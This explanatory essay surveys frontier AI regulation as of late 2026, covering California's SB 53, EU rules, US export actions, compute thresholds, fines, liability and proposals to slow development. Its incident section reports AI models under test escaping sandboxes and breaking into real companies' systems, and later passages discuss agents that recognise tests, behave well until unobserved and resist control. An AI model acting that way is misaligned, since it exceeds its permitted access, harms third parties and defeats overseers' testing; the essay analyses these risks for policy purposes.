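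China comes closer to prior approval. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services are open to the public and could influence opinion. A large part of the purpose is political control of content, so passing is weak evidence of whether a model would help with a weapon. In November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng, the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life.

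### Washington in 2026

Congress has passed no comparable law, so the Trump administration has relied on orders, export controls and agreements. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) traces the current arrangement to Executive Order 14409, issued in June. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

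On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a directive to halt foreign use of the models, since export controls govern what leaves the country. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, because a request is hard to refuse when it comes from an official who has just taken a rival's product off the market.

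The withdrawal shows that a government can act within a day, which no state disclosure law allows. But the administration has not published the testing framework, and in early November was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. Outsiders don't know which models it covers or what a model must do to pass. The secrecy is a particular problem because the administration had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a contract dispute months earlier, and a published standard would have helped show that the withdrawal was about safety.

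On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that auditors would check the companies against are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

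| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement powers since 2 August |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, starts 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted, starts in 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Federal testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished |
| White House accord | Voluntary |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER | Proposals |
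| California's November plan | Recommendations |

### When models under test attacked real companies

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 were a hard case for these laws. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a sealed environment for risky software. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done the same.

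Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes cases in which staff had told models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

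SB 53 was in force, yet the state said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. It has four parts:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
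- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the part about deception could plausibly apply, and an escape alone does not satisfy it. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers without deceiving its developer can fall outside all four.

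| Law | In force in July 2026? | What it requires, and when |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | No | Report within 72 hours |
| SB 315 | No | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties yes, enforcement powers from 2 August | Under the code of practice, report a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days |

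If a developer discovered a similar break-in on 1 March 2027, and every law counted it as a reportable incident, the developer would have to notify New York by 4 March, the Commission by 6 March and California by 16 March. But New York's shorter deadline would make no difference if its officials read "critical safety incident" as narrowly as California's did. Illinois's auditors could be more useful, because they might find a badly sealed test environment before a model escapes from it.

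It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption applies to the incidents. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although that phrase seems to mean a planned trial rather than an accident. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model that was already on sale when the test took place.

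By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month.

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which once opposed the law, asked the state in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This change would cover the Hugging Face attack and give officials early warning from incidents that cause little damage, whereas the present definition mostly applies only after someone has been hurt.

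### Which models the law covers

A better definition of an incident helps only if the law applies to the model. SB 53 counts the operations in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 for an update. The law covers the model because the total, 1.05 × 10^26, exceeds the threshold of 10^26, even though no single stage does. The text doesn't mention failed runs, small experiments or the computing that a teacher model uses to produce training material for a student model.

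California's way of counting training operations is fairly broad, but it may not be broad enough. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a clarification on Twitter, cited on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes post-training. If so, California's law doesn't cover those models even with its wider count.

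Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Mythos and Fable may still exceed the threshold. In that case Anthropic would remain a large frontier developer, but the duty to publish a report at release applies only to models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports for its other models anyway, but a less willing company could omit them.

Soon after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could put riskier models below the threshold. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to produce this year would take 5 × 10^25 next year. The law would cover the first model with that ability but not later models that needed less computation, which could do just as much harm.

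Legislators chose computing power because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to favour triggers that are simple, known in advance and open to checking by outsiders. Computing power is hard for outsiders to check. Kaplan notes that public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high, so outsiders could not tell whether a model was above the threshold.

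A lower threshold would cover more of the frontier, but as computing gets cheaper, it would also cover more small companies. Another option is to choose which companies to regulate by how much they spend. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, also introduced on 7 December, that would apply to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10^25 operations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests other quantities to track, such as how much AI research the AI itself performs.

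| Trigger | Known before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Yes | Misses efficient frontier models |
| 10^25 operations | Yes | Covers more small developers every year |
| Research spending plus 10^25 | Mostly | Misses cheap copies of strong models |
| Tested ability | No | Tests can miss abilities, and models can recognise tests |
| Share of research done by AI | No | Outsiders need access to the company to check it |

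Spending seems the best trigger for company-wide duties, such as planning, security and incident reports. Accountants already measure it, and a law could then cover all the company's models, including those it never releases. Tested ability is a better trigger for safeguards on a particular model. EU law already allows a mix of triggers, because the Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

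California can't quickly change what triggers its law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust the definition. The department can therefore only recommend a change and wait for legislators to pass a new law.

### SB 53 after one year

Nobody outside the state government can yet say how well companies have complied. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must start reporting in January 2027. Their reports will contain only combined, anonymous information, and the underlying incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

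Companies publish frameworks and reports on new models, and Anthropic has explained its policy revisions. According to the statute itself, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. These documents are therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything, though it has probably made the frameworks harder to abandon.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report published in November, Ziosi (2026) sees the law's purpose as producing evidence for later rules. Ziosi concludes that California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's first year was disappointing as a source of evidence, since the best-known incidents produced plenty of it but none came through the law.

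For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover its contractors' conversations. SB 53 allows a fine when a company fails to follow its own framework, but only the attorney general can sue. Whether this lapse qualifies depends on the framework's wording at the time.

### Whether the fines matter

An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million, which was later cut to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $50 billion, it is about ten minutes of revenue. The European maximum for the larger company would be $1.5 billion.

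Suppose that if this larger company followed its framework, its next model would be delayed by a week, at a cost of $200 million. A guaranteed $1 million fine would not be enough to make it comply, but a one-in-five chance of a $1.5 billion fine would, because the expected cost is $300 million. California's fines can add up because they apply per violation, but it would take 1,500 fines of $1 million to reach the European figure of $1.5 billion.

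Besides any fine, a company that breaks the law may lose customers, and investors can sue a listed company that misled them, which now matters to Anthropic. These pressures depend on the public finding out, so they are weakest for violations involving the confidential reports on models that companies use internally. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold must report critical incidents, but the statute sets no fine if it doesn't.

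### Liability and insurance

Unlike a fixed fine, damages grow with the harm. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The final law preserves existing rights to sue, so an injured person can still try an ordinary negligence claim.

The claimant usually has to prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm. Both are hard to prove in misuse cases, because a criminal made the decisive choice and the developer holds the records. Hugging Face would have a simpler claim, since no criminal's decision came between OpenAI's test and the break-in. A developer's published framework can also help claimants by showing what the company considered reasonable care.

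The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage will have to prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

Liability works badly when a harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm to society is $50 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $2 million. A $10 million safeguard that halves the risk would save society $25 million a year but the company only $1 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

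Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap. An insurer liable for $20 billion would charge a premium that reflects the risk, and would want to inspect the safeguards first. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and in return caps their liability. The public bears much of the risk above the cap. SB 53 does not require insurance.

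### Can a government stop a developer from publishing weights?

None of these laws bans open-weight models. Under SB 53, letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so a covered developer must publish its risk summary by the time it releases the weights. The EU's exemption for open models does not remove the duties on models with systemic risk. The Commission could restrict such a model's access to the market, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

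An American ban on large open models would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody can read billions of numbers for their meaning, although researchers learn from studying them. Even if courts treated weights as speech, the government could defend a narrow restriction on a model that tests had shown to be dangerous, but a general ban would be much harder to justify.

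Export controls would not easily fill the gap, because American export rules have long exempted most software and technology that is already public. They worked on Fable 5 because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. California's proposed shutdown power is also limited once weights are public, so any legal control on weights has to take effect before publication. A state fine would also do little to deter a developer abroad with no business in the United States.

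### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged it in November 2026 after Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a federal law with outside testing and government power to block risky training (Axios, *AI leaders beg*). A month earlier, Sacks had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, objecting that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

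The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $100 million in revenue spends 5% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion spends 0.01%. A large developer can therefore gain from a rule it must also follow. A fixed threshold makes this worse over time. If a small developer now trains with 10^24 operations and triples its computing power every year, it will cross 10^25 in about two years.

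Supporters of regulation can reply that the enacted state laws impose their main duties only on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and that Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic itself. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast.

The history of SB 53 points to a different kind of capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them. After industry lobbying, California passed a law with no audits, no new liability and a maximum fine one-tenth of the original. The pool of independent experts is also small. Of the people who wrote or advised on Carnegie's report about the law, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the state office that receives the incident reports. This is a reason to publish the rationale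 for each rule and to pay public officials enough to keep them, though none of it shows that anyone acted improperly.

A simple remedy for Sacks's complaint about the draft bill is to exempt companies below a revenue or spending threshold that rises over time. This would protect start-ups while still covering the companies whose models broke into other people's systems.

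## Whether plans and laws can be enough

Sparing start-ups may answer the charge of regulatory capture, but it won't satisfy people who doubt planning and regulation altogether. Some think no plan or law can control the most advanced systems, and others think governments should put their effort elsewhere.

### Systems that nobody can safely test

Most company plans rely on testing a model before release. In April 2024 Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two colleagues argued in *Science* that testing would fail for one kind of system. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) summarises the paper for the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked. It concerns long-term planning agents, which choose actions by how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. The argument has three premises:

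- A capable enough agent has a reason to prevent people from interfering with it, because interference could keep it from its goal.
- If it can recognise a test, it has a reason to behave well until the test is over.
- A test realistic enough to reveal its intentions would give it a real chance to escape human control.

A good test result would therefore be weak evidence that an agent is safe, and a more informative test could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents), and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

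Some evidence now supports the last two premises. Models increasingly recognise tests, and the break-ins of summer 2026 showed that a poorly isolated test can harm outsiders. Those incidents don't support the first premise, since Anthropic found recklessness in its models but no attempt at concealment. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, adds that a dangerous model may be stolen even if its developer tests it properly and decides not to release it.

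Developers can reply that they have other evidence besides a finished model's behaviour. They can study weaker versions, watch how tendencies develop in training, look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and give agents only short tasks with narrow permissions. These methods help with present models. Developers can mostly only hope that they will be enough for much stronger ones, because the leading interpretability teams no longer expect a full explanation of how models work soon, and customers want agents that can work for longer. The argument therefore counts heavily against plans to build first and test afterwards, but not against regulation, since Cohen and colleagues were asking for a stricter law.

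Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can control a superintelligence. One of his arguments is that a system can't follow the order "Disobey!", because following it would itself be disobedience. This proves that no system can carry out every conceivable order, but people don't need that much control. They need a system that stops when told to, which the paradox doesn't rule out.

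Yampolskiy also draws on results such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, as they have for seL4, the core of an operating system. But they wrote seL4 with proof in mind, and nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will behave well in the outside world. Yampolskiy is right that no one has shown that a superintelligence can be controlled. That is a good reason to make developers prove they can control one before they build it, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

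His other worry is that control would have to work forever. A 1% risk of irreversible failure every year adds up to a 63% risk over a century. But if the risk started at 1% and halved each year, the total would stay below 2% over any period. So the outcome depends on whether safety improves faster than the systems become more dangerous, which can't be settled by mathematical proof.

### Why competing developers cut safety

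Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to spend money and time on safety. The table gives their yearly profits in billions of dollars.

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 14 |
| A cuts safety | A 14, B 3 | A 5, B 5 |

If B is careful, A earns 14 by cutting safety and 10 by being careful. If B cuts safety, A earns 5 by cutting safety too and 3 by being careful. A therefore earns more by cutting safety whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both cut safety, they earn only 5 each, because accidents lose them money and trust. They would have earned 10 each if both had been careful.

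An enforceable penalty can change this. If cutting safety carried an expected penalty of $5 billion, a company that did it would earn $9 billion against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, so both would do better to be careful. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if regulators caught half of all violations, the fine would have to be $10 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover is $1.5 billion.

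If the penalty for cutting safety is too small, the likely result is that one company cuts safety and the other doesn't. With an expected penalty of 3, a company that cuts safety gets 11 against a careful rival, more than the 10 it would get by being careful, but only 2 against a careless rival, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. Having one careless company instead of two would be a clear improvement for fraud, but perhaps a small one for a danger that a single careless company can create. The power to hold back a model until its developer fixes it works better against such a danger, because it removes the profit from releasing early.

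Real developers have other reasons to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. Rivals copied Anthropic's safety framework, but competition also helped persuade Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Amodei doesn't think reputation is enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk.

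Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a harsher race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins everything. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

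Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by *d*, and suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the other team must choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, and it then wins safely with about that probability. If it stays behind, the leader's victory is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. It will overtake if

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *es* > *d*

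The leader can therefore raise its safety level to *d* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, before the other team has a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 60%, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Better information can also increase it, because teams that know how far ahead or behind they are can cut safety accordingly. This is a problem for proposals that developers publish measures of their progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that its figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. But without such information,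 developers can't check that rivals are keeping an agreement.

The model is more useful for identifying what makes a race more dangerous than for predicting how dangerous the present one is. It assumes a single finish line, one winner and no government, but several companies keep releasing AI systems, customers can leave a careless company, and regulators can intervene. The model also leaves out the possibility that a trailing developer causes a disaster.

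### Whether rules can arrive in time

Most of the proposed SAFE AI Act, a bill on frontier models, would apply only after 18 months. Eighteen months ago, in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 and o3 were among the leading models. The length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows about fivefold in 18 months by AISI's earlier estimate, and about fourteenfold by its later one. At those rates, a rule written for models that can do an hour of expert work would first apply to models that can do 5 to 14 hours of it.

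In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a full day to greet another tree. The comparison fits legislatures but not every part of government. The Commerce Department, for example, acted quickly against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though without a published standard. A legislature could grant emergency powers in advance, with published grounds for using them, a time limit and a right of appeal. Amodei's November plan similarly asks for a defined process to prevent secretive decisions.

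Laws can also let an agency set the details that go out of date fastest. The duty to assess a new model's risks can stay the same for years, while a threshold measured in computing operations may be out of date before it takes effect. EU law already gives the Commission some freedom to change such details, while California's officials have to wait for legislators to change them. An agency with more freedom is a more attractive target for lobbying, and it needs staff who understand the models.

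Regulatory delay is a serious objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to duties such as reporting incidents and admitting auditors. But even a fast agency can react only to what it knows. If models start to improve each other within weeks, the government may have to slow that process directly to have time for any other response.

### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that controlling models is mostly the wrong aim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species.

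*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will take decades, because businesses and public services have to reorganise before they can use a new ability. It also argues that danger depends largely on where and how people use a model. A request to write a persuasive email is harmless or criminal depending on who receives the email and why, and the model usually can't see that, so an email filter or a bank's payment check may do more good than a refusal. The paper also argues that trying to keep powerful models within a few companies concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If one of those companies loses control of its model's weights, a society that relied on restriction has little else to protect it.

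*AI as Normal Technology* therefore favours resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, through secure software, good hospitals, screening of DNA orders, incident reporting and a variety of suppliers. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan sums up the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." Much of the work on resilience would be worth doing even without AI, so governments can do it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI will become.

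The main reply is that some harm cannot be undone. A bank can refund a customer and a hospital can restore its files, but resilience requires enough people and institutions to survive and recover. An engineered epidemic might kill millions before a vaccine was ready. Building resilience can also take longer than imposing a restriction. Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview immediately, while maintainers have yet to patch most of the open-source flaws the company reported.

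Restrictions and resilience complement each other for harms that people can recover from. If restrictions halve the number of successful attacks and resilience halves the damage from each, total damage falls by three quarters. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to single points of failure is a good reason to have both.

Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital may need years to change its procedures, but a developer can put a new model to work on its successor the day training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor have since allowed for this possibility. In November 2025 they wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure for now, that transparency and auditing help, and that a secret, rapid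 cycle of AI improving AI would be bad. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they clarify their original essay and announce a book for 2027. They still reject drastic measures based on the idea of uncontrollable superintelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, restates their view that such measures would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal.

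### How flying and nuclear power became safer

People who trust regulation often point to aviation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines and instruments contributed, but so did licensing, compulsory maintenance and independent crash investigation.

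The industry learned much of this from accidents. Two Comet airliners broke up in 1954 before engineers understood how repeated pressurisation cracked the fuselage. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington. A United crew had narrowly missed the same ridge six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The government then set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA so that pilots could admit mistakes to someone other than their regulator.

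Something similar happened in nuclear power. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators recovered in time. Nobody made sure that other plants learned from it, and in 1979 the same kind of fault led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, though the containment building held. The industry then founded an institute through which plants inspect one another and share their mistakes.

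AI companies could copy this part of both industries at little cost. California's reporting rule did not cover the attack on Hugging Face because the damage was too small, yet reporting near misses is what saved lives in aviation. Aviation also shows the danger of letting companies assess themselves. The FAA had delegated much of the safety approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) raises a related concern about private testers. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top grades. He would prefer an organisation like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

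The analogy fails for the worst dangers, however, because nobody can improve a safeguard by trial and error if the first failure is irreversible. Three accidents have melted reactor cores at commercial power plants since 1979, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. With about 440 reactors running, that rate means about one such accident every 15 years. Chernobyl and Fukushima were terrible, but the nuclear industry survived to learn from them.

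An aircraft design also changes slowly once an authority has approved it, while leading developers replace their models every few months. Engineers understand why metal cracks far better than anyone understands why a language model acts as it does. Hackers also deliberately look for weaknesses that inspectors miss, whereas metal cracks without any intent to evade inspection. The analogy therefore suits frequent harms such as fraud much better than an engineered pandemic or a loss of control.

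### Proposals to slow down

If safety work can't keep up with AI models, one answer is to slow their development. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower growth in capabilities so that work on the risks could catch up. His November plan proposes legislation to do this. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, it would ban companies from using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed. It would also block the training or release of models whose safety and security had not improved along with their abilities.

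The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human direction. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this gap as a sign of competitive pressure.

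How much a wait matters depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. If it kept to that pace, a 14-day wait would cover about a fifth of each cycle. A 90-day wait would be longer than the cycle, so the company would always be doing its research with a model at least one generation old. Neither wait would stop progress, because people and the older AI systems could keep improving models in the meantime.

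Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls this "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. In that time the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. This suggests that the delay was useful, and also that a leading developer had been working with many weaknesses.

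Critics raise three objections to Amodei's plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but thinks Amodei merely asserts that careful work will be enough for far stronger ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This objection is stronger against Anthropic's voluntary steps than against Amodei's bill, which would let governments overrule Anthropic too. Lorica raises the practical question of whether it counts as self-improvement when a coding agent improves a training program, or runs experiments and picks the best result. A law has to define this, or companies will decide for themselves.

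### Limits based on a single measure

On the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

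OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. A perplexity of 2 means that a model's text predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

Kaplan has published figures to support his objection that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, although their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

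Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with the example of a model that can't use the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable.

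His last objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

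The limit could still be useful despite these objections. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved the same way, a strict limit would cut a year's progress to a little over six months' worth. Ivanov isn't sure they would, especially once companies had nothing else to improve. Larsen and colleagues think the limit would help somewhat as part of a wider set of measures, though less than other ways of slowing down.

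### Bans and international agreement

Other people want to stop before superintelligence. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would outlaw it in the United States. *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, has a more detailed plan. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous. Aguirre would make developers of such systems strictly liable for harm, so that an injured person wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Governments would also cap the computation behind any model's output, initially at 10^27 operations.

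Aguirre compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Unlike uranium, chips can contain built-in controls. A chip could report its location, block its own connection to a large cluster, or stop working unless someone renewed its licence. A few companies dominate the supply chain, so inspectors would need only their cooperation.

But recent figures weaken the case for the proposed cap. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than a tenth of Aguirre's limit. If training efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, in two years 10^27 operations will achieve what would take 3.6 × 10^28 today. Aguirre expects that the cap may have to be lowered, and that computation might eventually stop being a useful guide. The plan would work best if governments acted while the most dangerous systems still needed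 enormous computing clusters.

Any strict limit also needs agreement between countries, above all the United States and China. Without one, a foreign developer is in the position of company B in the payoff table, with no regulator to fine it. Amodei supports talks with China on safety but wants to keep denying it advanced chips. These aims conflict because an agreement needs some trust, which export controls are unlikely to build, though they may give China a reason to negotiate. The two governments have taken modest first steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

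Britain is trying a broader approach. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Principles like these won't restrain a government that sees an advantage in breaking them. But countries could use them to agree on what counts as an incident and who should be told about it, which a binding agreement would also need to specify.

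### The case against any slowdown

Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Nuclear power shows how caution can backfire. By the usual estimates, coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, so rules that make reactors too expensive can cause more deaths than they prevent.

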